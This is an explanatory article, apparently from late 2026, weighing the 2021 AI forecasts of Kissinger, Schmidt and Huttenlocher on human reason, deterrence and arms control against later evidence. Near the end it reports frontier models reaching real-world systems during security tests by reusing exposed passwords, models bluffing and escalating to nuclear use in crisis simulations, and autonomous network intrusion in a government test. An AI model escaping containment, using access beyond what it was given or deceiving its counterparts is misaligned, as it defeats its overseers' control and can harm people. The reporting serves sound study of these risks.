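# Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's 2021 forecasts on AI, security and human reason

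## What did the three authors publish in 2021, and how was it received?

*The Age of AI: And Our Human Future* is a book on artificial intelligence (AI) by Henry Kissinger, a former US secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist. Little, Brown published it in November 2021. They argue that machines able to do work that once took human intelligence will change how people come to know the world and how states threaten and restrain one another. That same month, they made the argument about human knowledge in a Wall Street Journal essay, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*.

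### The authors and the origin of the book

Kissinger brought expertise in nuclear strategy to the book. He had written about nuclear weapons since the 1950s, as Reiss (2025) recalls in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*. As President Nixon's national security adviser, he negotiated the 1972 SALT agreement, the first in a series that capped American and Soviet nuclear forces. He was 98 when the book came out and died two years later. In a television interview that Bove (2023) reported in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*, he described his work on AI as an attempt to repeat "what I did with respect to nuclear weapons".

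Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011 and its executive chairman until 2017. He then chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body whose members were nominated by Congress and the executive branch. The Commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. In their *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress that month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They wanted the armed forces to be ready to fight with AI by 2025, and federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also asked Washington to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor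 in the American interest.

Huttenlocher had taught computer science at Cornell and MIT and worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, according to his biography at the bookseller Tertulia. By 2021 he was dean of MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing.

The project began with a conference talk on AI that Kissinger nearly skipped. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, his June 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he recalls that he was about to skip the session when the speaker's opening kept him in his seat. In December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, he said instead that Schmidt, whom he barely knew, stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The date is also uncertain. The essay implies 2015, but the introduction to *Henry Kissinger’s Last Crusade*, TIME's interview with both men, places the talk at the 2016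 Bilderberg conference. The speaker described a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and Kissinger wondered what would happen to human history once machines gained knowledge by methods of their own.

In his 2018 essay, Kissinger raised three worries about AI. It may misread its instructions because it lacks context, and produce results that nobody intended. It may do exactly what people ask and still change how they think and what they value. Or it may reach its goals without being able to explain how. The later argument about reason grew out of this last worry. Kissinger ended by asking for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. He complained that governments were more likely to study AI's uses in security and intelligence than its effect on the human condition.

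Kissinger told TIME that Schmidt then set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks, and that afterwards the two invited Huttenlocher to help them write the ideas down. The three met every Sunday afternoon for a year. Kissinger's precedent was a group of professors from Harvard, MIT and Caltech who, when he was a graduate student, met most Saturday afternoons to discuss what could be done about nuclear weapons. He credited them with the idea of arms control. In August 2019 the three tried out their argument in a joint article for The Atlantic, *The Metamorphosis*, which already contains a short version of the security forecasts.

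### Which text contains which argument

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher make their security argument in their book's fifth chapter, "Security and World Order". On 12 November 2021, Newsweek ran an authorised excerpt, *Machines Don't Blink* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021), on the planning and conduct of war. Their essay in The Wall Street Journal is about the primacy of human reason, their phrase for the Enlightenment idea that human reasoning is our chief means of explaining the world. Its only sentence on war is a question about whether a commander should heed an AI's advice if following it would cause damage or casualties, and it does not discuss deterrence or arms control.

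The fifth chapter assumes readers know some Cold War terms. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains, so it depends on the attacker having a fair idea of what the other side can do. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use between rivals who remain rivals, so it requires verification, a way for each side to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Missile silos suited both deterrence and arms control because they are big and stay in one place, so satellites can photograph them and analysts can count them. Washington and Moscow could therefore freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972, and each could check the other's total by satellite. Software can't be counted that way, unlike nuclear technology, which Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations "was large and could be counted".

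### Predictions, recommendations and missing dates

The authors mix predictions with recommendations, and the two need different tests. A prediction can be checked against events, but the test of a recommendation is whether governments followed it and, if they did, whether it worked.

The main predictions are these:

- Human reason will lose its primacy, because AI will find out things about the world faster than people can and in ways they may not understand.
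- Deterrence will weaken, because rivals will no longer be able to judge what the other side's AI can do.
- Arms control will lose its old basis in disclosure, because a state that reveals an AI capability gives away the advantage of having it.
- The speed of AI will push states to automate their defences, which cuts decision time, the time leaders have between a warning and the moment they must act.

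The first comes from the essay. The second and third were already in The Atlantic in 2019. For the fourth, Gardels's Noema magazine review, *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes the book's warning about a "drive toward automaticity".

Gardels also quotes most of the security recommendations. Leaders of rival states should talk regularly and agree on ways to lengthen decision time in a crisis. Each nuclear power should carry out a fail-safe review, checking its command and warning systems for ways they could fail or be attacked. The leading AI powers should pursue nonproliferation, keeping the most dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Above all, there should be human control, meaning that a person and not an AI system decides whether to use force. The essay also proposes a US commission with members from many fields.

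Almost none of the predictions has a date or a probability. A typical one, as quoted by Gardels, is that "in time" the big online platforms may end up "uniting blocs of users in separate realities". Nothing that happens by 2026, or by 2040, would contradict that. At least one prediction was deliberately vague. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that a race to build human-level general intelligence could set off something like a nuclear arms race, but because the authors did not know when, "we simply say this is a possibility". The clearest dates come from outside the book. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that driverless cars were likely to be prevalent within a decade, and Schmidt told the Council that computers would begin to set their own objectives in about fifteen years, or around 2036.

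A defender of an undated prediction can always say that it hasn't come true yet, and without probabilities nobody can score the authors against forecasters who gave numbers. Warnings are also hard to test, because a government that heeds one may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Readers can still check whether events have moved in the predicted direction and for the predicted reasons, for example whether rivals have concealed their AI capabilities or whether arms talks have stalled over disclosure.

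Schmidt told TIME that people in his field can predict technology "pretty accurately within a 10-year horizon, certainly a five-year horizon", and that the authors had tried to "write down what is going to happen". By that standard, the five-year period for judging the forecasts ended in November 2026. But Schmidt was confident about predicting technology, and the security predictions depend at least as much on how governments behave.

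### Reviews

The warmest reviews came from people who write about foreign affairs. The publisher's page for the 2022 paperback of Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher's *The Age of AI* quotes the broadcaster Fareed Zakaria ("Absolutely masterful") and The Economist, whose reviewer called it "a muscular contribution to one of the 21st century's most pressing debates". Publishers choose such quotes to sell copies, so they are better evidence of the authors' standing than of the argument's strength. Joseph Nye (2021), a political scientist with long experience in nuclear policy, called the book fascinating in a review for Project Syndicate, and Gardels called it a "seminal primer".

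Reviewers who wanted to learn about AI itself got less from the book. Publishers Weekly called it "stolid and unimaginative" in its *The Age of A.I* review. Glenn (2023), writing for the US Army War College in *Book Review*, said that readers who know AI well will find little new, but that the implications for national security deserve attention.

The harshest review in a military journal was John Sutherlin's *The Age of AI* (2023), in Joint Force Quarterly. Sutherlin complains of a "nebulous description of a decades-old issue" and thin research, and thinks the book would have been more relevant fifteen years earlier. He suggests reading it as a policy briefing, which removes most of the disappointment. His best point is to ask "How?" when Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher call for governments, universities and companies to set limits on AI, and it is fair to ask the same of every recommendation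 in the security chapter. He is less reliable on the book's technical claims. He says the authors suggest that the language model GPT-3 was close to consciousness, but Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had decided not to address machine consciousness.

Doug Henwood, who covered the Council lecture and the book together for The Nation, complained instead that the authors "largely accepted the breathless claims of AI promoters as fact". He argued that skill at chess or Go may tell us more about those games than about AI, and that driving a car, which looks mundane, is far harder. He also pointed out that editors had assembled a much-admired newspaper article by GPT-3 from the best parts of eight attempts. These details were sound, but his broader conclusion, that AI's big payoff is always just around the corner and never quite arrives, has held up poorly, and the authors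 judged the pace of the technology more accurately than he did. Within a year OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and by May 2023 Bove was describing record use by people and businesses.

### Did Schmidt's interests shape the argument?

Henwood also mentioned that Schmidt still owned about 1 percent of Google's stock. Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman, two scholars of technology and its social effects, laid out the full charge of self-interest in The American Prospect (2021). They read the book as a companion to the Commission's report and part of a campaign to present the big technology companies as too important to the national interest for Washington to regulate or break up. They argued that repeating that AI is inevitable helps this campaign by keeping the public from seeing that it has a choice. They also noted that most of the book's examples come from Google or companies it owns, among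 them AlphaZero, AlphaFold, BERT, Google Translate and Google Search, while Microsoft's best-known appearance is its racist chatbot Tay. John Waters made a similar charge from the right in *Morality in the Age of Machines*, published in First Things.

Records and news reports give the suspicion some support. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that sued the Commission for its records, found that Schmidt's ethics disclosure ran to 38 pages, when such disclosures are usually no longer than a dozen. It also drew attention to his role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that markets AI to the Pentagon. EPIC later reported that the government had withheld the entire disclosure. In October 2022, CNBC found, in a report that Newsio reposted, that Schmidt had made several direct investments in AI start-ups while he chaired the Commission. One ethics expert called this a conflict of interest. CNBC found no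 indication that he had broken any rule, and noted that Congress had designed the Commission as a body of industry participants. After the Commission closed, Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and several of the Commission's leaders moved there. Fortune (2025) described him as a big part of bringing Silicon Valley and Washington together.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument, but it cannot show that the argument is wrong. Some of the facts also fit the charge poorly. Schmidt had investments on both sides of the rivalry he warned about. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, reported that one Schmidt foundation had invested in a fund tied to Chinese AI, and cited Bloomberg's finding that another held shares in Tencent and Alibaba. Kissinger had called Google a threat to civilisation when Schmidt first invited him to speak there,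 and he told TIME that the visit had not removed his fear of one private organisation controlling so much information. As for the alleged product placement, AlphaZero was already in Kissinger's solo essay of 2018, and the other two main examples in the Wall Street Journal essay, the antibiotic halicin and GPT-3, came from MIT and OpenAI.

The conflict-of-interest charge is strongest on inevitability, public spending and regulation, where the argument and the interest align. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that the European Union's draft AI law would "effectively kill the AI industry in Europe". Marc Rotenberg, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*, objected to the "unquestioned assertion of inevitability" without resting his case on anyone's shareholdings. The charge is weaker against the security forecasts. A man who wants the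 Pentagon to buy AI gains little by telling it that AI weapons will be unpredictable, or by calling, as Schmidt did in TIME, for "mutual limits, on how fast these systems run". Still, the limits he backed in an official capacity would have changed little. Human authorisation of nuclear weapons was already American policy when Schmidt and colleagues asked Washington to affirm it, and they opposed the limit that would have cost defence suppliers real business, a ban on autonomous weapons.

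## Is AI ending the primacy of human reason, as the essay predicted?

The essay that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote for The Wall Street Journal makes its argument in four steps:

1. People have relied on reason, "our ability to investigate, understand and elaborate", since the Enlightenment.
2. AI now perceives parts of the world faster than people do, differently, and sometimes in ways that people don't understand.
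3. A system built for one task may therefore uncover facts about reality that people had no way of noticing.
4. So people have to redefine their own role. If AI "thinks", the authors ask, "what are we?"

The essay then becomes a list of unanswered questions, such as whether an AI that writes the year's best screenplay should win the Oscar.

The prediction depends mostly on the claim that people can't understand AI's results. Speed alone changes little, since pocket calculators are faster than people and did not end the Age of Reason. A different approach isn't much of a threat either, provided people can study it and learn from it. Reason would lose its primacy if people had to accept a body of important results without being able to follow them. The authors are also inconsistent about timing. They write that AI "will challenge" the primacy of reason and then, one paragraph later, that it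 "is obviating" it. The present-tense claim requires evidence that already existed in 2021, and they offer three examples.

### Chess, an antibiotic and a language model

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher use AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017, as an example of a machine that produces its own ideas. Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that it used strategies no human had tried in two thousand years of chess records, and that "the puzzle for the future" was how it arrived at them.

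Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, began to address the puzzle by searching AlphaZero's neural network for concepts. They represented each concept as a direction in the numbers the network computes from a chess position. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that they could teach to a second AI program. They then tried to teach some of these to four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700.

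Each grandmaster tried puzzles built on three or four concepts, studied the lines AlphaZero would have played, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's choice. All four improved, from 0 to 42 percent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. The samples were small, with only 12 to 16 puzzles per player in each round, so the last player's gain comes to one extra puzzle. There was also no comparison group that tried the final set without the lesson. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed it in the last.

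Still, some of the world's strongest players saw moves that seemed "not natural" to them and learned to find a fair number of them. In chess, at least, people lacked understanding in 2021 partly because they hadn't been taught. How much of AlphaZero's play can't be taught is still unknown, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded whatever the second program couldn't learn.

Halicin, an antibiotic from MIT, was supposed to show AI exploring "unexplained methods of killing bacteria". When Schmidt praised the drug at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger interrupted to say that the scientists "do not know why" it works.

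Kissinger was right that the AI model gave no reasons why halicin works, but wrong that the scientists had none. *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the paper in the journal Cell that announced the drug, devotes a section to the question. Bacteria store energy by keeping a difference in acidity and in electric charge across their cell membrane, and halicin appears to collapse the difference in acidity. The team reached this conclusion in the laboratory by looking at which genes the bacteria turned up or down, finding that the drug weakened as they made the growth medium less acidic, and watching a fluorescent dye that responds to the charge across the membrane. The model had no part in this, since it only predicted whether a molecule would stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing.

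AI was also less necessary for finding halicin than the three authors suggested. They equated "prohibitively expensive" with "impossible", and Schmidt spoke of going through 100 million compounds. Stokes and colleagues found halicin in a library of 6,111 molecules already under investigation for human diseases; halicin had been investigated for diabetes. Their screen of 107 million molecules turned up eight other candidates. Conventional screens can cover hundreds of thousands of compounds, so a laboratory could have found halicin without AI, though none had.

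Six years on, halicin still isn't a medicine. Valavarasu, Marathe and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* that it has not got past preclinical evaluation. In *Halicin*, a laboratory study of resistant bacteria from Moroccan patients, the researchers needed 16 micrograms per millilitre to stop a standard strain of *E. coli*, compared with 2 for the strain in the Cell paper.

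Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were premature in writing that GPT-3's text met Alan Turing's standard of behaviour indistinguishable from a human being's. Turing's standard involves a conversation in which a judge questions a hidden partner by text and tries to tell whether it is a person. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have published three such tests, with chats of up to five minutes. None included GPT-3, but two included its successor GPT-3.5, and all three included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

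*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 did worse than ELIZA in a public online test. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 did much better in a controlled experiment with 500 people, a newer version of the model and a revised prompt. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used Turing's harder original design, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and has to pick the person. The table gives the share of games in which judges took each partner for the human.

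| Test | ELIZA | GPT-3.5 | Best model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, one partner, public website | 22% | 5–20% | 50% (GPT-4) | 66% |
| 2024, one partner, controlled | 22% | 50% | 54% (GPT-4) | 67% |
| 2025, person and machine together | 23% | not included | 73% (GPT-4.5) | 27% against GPT-4.5 |

GPT-4.5 reached 73 percent only when Jones and Bergen told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that instruction it got 36 percent. In earlier studies with the three-way design, judges spotted older models more than 90 percent of the time.

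The essay was about three years early. Passing the Turing test was also weak evidence for its thesis, because it has little to do with reason or with discovering things about the world that people can't. Judges mostly made small talk and went by tone and style, and a model that showed too much knowledge risked being identified as a machine.

### A proof that nobody yet understands

In 2023 the three authors put their thesis more sharply in a second essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that Enlightenment science moved step by step, with each step "testable and teachable". AI supplies answers without the steps, so it adds to human knowledge "but not human understanding". They thought people would need entirely different methods to justify such answers, and that the answers might never be as certain.

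A far better test than chess or halicin came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The machine-checked proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer confirm every step, and he released no paper for people to read. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a digest of the first reactions, reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

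The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that the code proves that exact statement, and several independently written programs checked the logic. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks across all 175,187 files and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

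The proof is hard to understand. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November the guide was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves in full. Readers have to rely on the Lean code for the rest of the proof.

The authors were right, then, that AI could deliver knowledge well ahead of understanding, but wrong to expect that such knowledge would be less reliable. Lean rejects gaps in an argument that a human referee can overlook. Mathematicians did get the steps this time, and anyone may inspect any of the 17 million lines, though there are too many for anyone to read in full.

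Schmidt described a similar hypothetical to the Council on Foreign Relations in 2021. A computer decides to work on dark matter, the unseen mass that physicists infer from its gravity, and solves it in a way that "humans cannot understand". At that point, he said, people would realise that they were "no longer the top thinkers". The Riemann proof resembles his example in that people have the solution but don't understand the argument. But the machine didn't choose the problem itself, and Alpöge spent months guiding it.

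The lack of understanding may not last, either. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, so specialists already know much of the material. A shortened version appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. It has 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years, which is still very different from Schmidt's "cannot".

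Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer, which isn't possible for most reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. It reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. This is one organisation grading against its own standard, and the models are improving quickly. But deciding which finding matters is a large part of explaining anything, and people were still better at it on Epoch's tasks.

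### Would people hand over their thinking?

Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that much of human achievement came from people who had grappled with a problem for years. He feared that quick answers would tempt people to leave "the conceptual final thinking" to AI, and called this his deepest concern. In a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher added that critical thinking and writing "may atrophy". They also thought that AI could make learning faster and more individual, and they wanted teachers to train students in how to question it.

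Two randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had opposite results. Google DeepMind, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. That is more than a year of typical progress, and the stronger students gained most. Liu and colleagues, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

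A teacher led the sessions in Sierra Leone, which may explain the difference in results and would fit the authors' advice. But the trials also took place in different countries and measured different things, and Google was testing its own product. Lower grades fit Kissinger's fear, but they don't show that students had stopped thinking for themselves. The gains in Sierra Leone suggest that harm is avoidable.

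Marc Rotenberg, who runs a policy centre on AI, thought *The Age of AI* had dropped the worry altogether. In his review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls Kissinger's warning in "How the Enlightenment Ends" that AI would make bigger mistakes than people, and make them faster. He says that sentiment is "nowhere to be found" in the book. Instead, he finds pressure to go along with AI, and quotes the book's remark that failing to use a superior AI may come to look "perverse or even negligent". He also objects to the book's treatment of Immanuel Kant's view that human knowledge has limits as preparation for an AI that can go beyond them. Rotenberg points out that Kant's motto for the Enlightenment was to have the courage to use your own understanding, and asks whether the Age of AI might be a step back to an Age of Faith.

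The word "nowhere" goes too far. Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that the book's chief worry about defence was that a computer might start a war by mistake. At the same event, three days after the review appeared, Kissinger raised his old fear about human thinking. By 2023 Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher were warning in The Wall Street Journal of "unquestioning acceptance" and a return of "mystic religiosity", which is very close to Rotenberg's Age of Faith.

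Rotenberg makes a better point when he quotes the book's advice that societies reconcile these changes with their values, and answers that many governments had instead set out to make AI fit human values. The 2021 essay is closer to his view than the book he was reviewing, because it calls for people to shape AI with human values rather than defer to it or resist it.

### Schmidt's date and the proposed commission

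Schmidt made the argument's only dated forecast, that computers would begin to set their own objectives by about 2036. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that they would also think as well as people, but differently, and added that others disagreed.

By late 2026 two founders of Google DeepMind expected human-level AI well before Schmidt's date. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November Shane Legg put the chance of a minimal version before 2028 at over 50 percent, according to Digg. Their forecasts differ somewhat from Schmidt's, since a system could match human abilities and still work only on tasks people assign to it. Both men also have a stake in the technology. If they are right about ability, though,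 Schmidt's date is conservative.

The essay proposed a commission run by the US government, but the idea got little support, even from the essay's three authors. Rotenberg wrote in Issues in Science and Technology in December 2021 that the work Kissinger had called for in 2018 was "still to be done". That month Schmidt told the Council on Foreign Relations that no single commission or government report would be enough, and that economists, philosophers, biologists and anthropologists needed to join the discussion. In 2023 the three complained in The Wall Street Journal that the US government had not addressed the changes ahead. They didn't ask for the commission again, and wrote that containing society's reliance on machines would take "strong cultural norms, rather than legal enforcement".

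## Why did they expect AI to weaken deterrence, and has it?

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected AI to weaken deterrence by making rivals harder to predict. In the Cold War, missile counts and regular talks had made prediction possible. According to Gizmodo's summary of *The Age of AI*, they believe that deterrence and disarmament both depend on such predictions, and that AI disrupts them.

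They had several reasons:

- Nobody can count AI capabilities. Gardels quotes the authors asking how much of a lead would still matter in a crisis, and adds that a state in the dark about its rival will chase any advantage it can get.
- Even the owner of an AI weapon "may not know exactly how powerful it is", they wrote in a passage that Gizmodo quotes.
- An AI that flies an aircraft or searches for targets follows its own logic, so the signals and feints that work on a human commander may not work on it.
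- AI's speed cuts decision time and pushes states to automate, because the side that waits for a person may lose.
- Cyberattacks are hard to trace, and they can reach nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems through which a state orders, releases or holds back nuclear weapons.

The book's argument that AI will weaken deterrence has a gap, although Glenn called the book's arguments authoritative in his Army War College review. It depends on states becoming bolder when they can't tell how strong a rival is. A state in that position may gamble on an attack, but it may also decide to leave the rival alone.

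### A worked example

Suppose a state would gain 10 units from an attack and lose 100 from retaliation. The threat of retaliation deters the attack when the chance of retaliation times the loss is greater than the gain, so here the chance has to be above 10 percent.

| What the attacker believes about the chance of retaliation | Expected cost | Gain | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | No |
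| 5%, because of AI | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Unsure, but its estimates average 50% | 50 | 10 | No |

The drop from 90 percent to 5 represents what Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher feared. An attacker might come to believe that its AI can find nearly all of the enemy's missiles, or paralyse the enemy's command system. Its expected loss then falls from 90 to 5 and the attack seems worthwhile, so even a false belief could start a war.

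For an attacker who is merely unsure and puts the average chance of retaliation at 50 percent, the expected loss is still five times the gain. Now suppose the attacker doesn't know whether AI has cut that chance to 5 percent or left it at 90. If *q* is its confidence in the lower figure, the average is 0.05*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*), which falls below the break-even point of 10 percent only when *q* is above 94 percent. So the attacker has to be almost certain that its AI works as hoped, and the uncertainty that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher describe makes it harder to be that certain.

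This calculation makes deterrence look stronger than it is, because it assumes a leader who calmly weighs average outcomes and can accept the status quo. A leader who expects to lose power or territory by doing nothing has more to gain from an attack, and the threshold for deterring that leader rises with the gain.

Fear can also cause a war that nobody expects to win without heavy losses. A defender that thinks AI has exposed its weapons can't safely wait to find out whether an alarm is false, as it could if the weapons would survive an attack. Suppose it would suffer 100 units of damage if hit first, and 60 if it attacked first, because some of the enemy's weapons would survive. The expected damage from waiting is 100 times the chance that the enemy attacks, so attacking first looks better once the defender puts that chance above 60 percent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so each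 side's fear of being attacked gives the other more reason to attack first.

The authors' argument works best for cyberattacks, where the victim must identify the attacker before it can retaliate. If the victim has a 20 percent chance of identifying the attacker, and a 40 percent chance of retaliating once it has, the overall chance of retaliation is 8 percent. That is below the threshold, even though the victim's weapons are intact.

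### Cyberattacks by AI

AI's ability to break into networks has grown much as the authors feared. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute, a government research body, had not deliberately built a way into the network. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

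The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. It also puts the computing cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at about $50. The low cost matters for deterrence because there are more possible suspects when more people can afford an attack.

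Real attacks have been less dramatic. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a jump in attacks to match the record number of security patches. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses. Most victims had neglected basic security.

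A company network is also very different from a nuclear command system. Schmidt was not very worried about the present command systems. According to Jaworek, who works on nuclear policy at the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schmidt pointed out in a conversation there that they still rely on floppy disks, which are hard to hack. Schmidt expected this protection to disappear as the United States modernises its arsenal.

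The evidence better supports the claim that owners may not know what their AI will do. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests. Most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. These were testing accidents, and none of the models was a weapon. But four of the most capable developers failed to confine their own models to a test, and an army at war would have less time to check.

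### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight AI-run countries deal with one another for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are long out of date, and one lacked the usual safety training.

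Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more demanding simulation with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower, six times against each rival and once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the crisis, forecast its opponent's move, announced its intended move and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a move with a more aggressive one and told only the side whose move it had changed.

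Nuclear threats were poor deterrents. Opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a move at the nuclear level, which could be anything from a show of force upwards, and 18 percent of the time after the actual use of nuclear weapons. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule turned a lesser GPT-5.2 move into it in the other two cases.

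These models paid close attention to signals, contrary to what Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected of AI. They tracked whether opponents did what they announced, and they bluffed. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, which built trust. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases. The models may have behaved this way because they learned from human writing, including a great deal about Cold War strategy. The three authors were thinking of machines such as an AI pilot, which Payne did not test.

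Their worry about unpredictability has held up better. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every one to the other models, although it had the larger nuclear arsenal. In games with a deadline, it won 75 percent. In one of these it held back for 18 turns, then ordered a large nuclear strike on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had wrongly forecast a conventional attack from GPT-5.2's record, and had grown more confident in that forecast over the 18 turns.

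Payne warns that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario. His simulation has other limits. The countries were fictional, and every game had a winner. The instructions described one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, said that the opportunity might not come again, so a model that behaved recklessly may have been playing the role it was given.

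No people played the same games, so there is no human rate of nuclear use to compare with the 95 percent. Payne does cite a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis scenario and found the models significantly more aggressive. He also writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to the advice a leader might get from a model, and they suggest that this advice could change sharply depending on how an official describes the crisis.

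### When would a state take the risk?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, offers the best test of the pessimistic view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he asks when a government would do the dangerous things that pessimists predict. Strategic stability means that no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Horowitz argues that AI's effect on it depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate.

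A confident state has little to gain from handing decisions to a machine that might fail, but an insecure one might automate its warning systems, let local commanders launch without further orders, or fire as soon as a warning arrives. Horowitz thinks North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting than the United States would. Russia has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear-armed craft, including a torpedo called Poseidon, though experts disagree about whether it exists. A forecast about insecure states is more useful than one about a general "drive toward automaticity", because it identifies the states to watch.

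AI could itself undermine that confidence. Software that combines data from drones and undersea sensors might help track the mobile launchers and submarines that second-strike forces rely on. Horowitz doubts this would be enough for a successful first strike. An attacker would have to find launchers spread across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them all before they moved. At sea, limited battery power and the difficulty of communicating under water restrict what drones can do.

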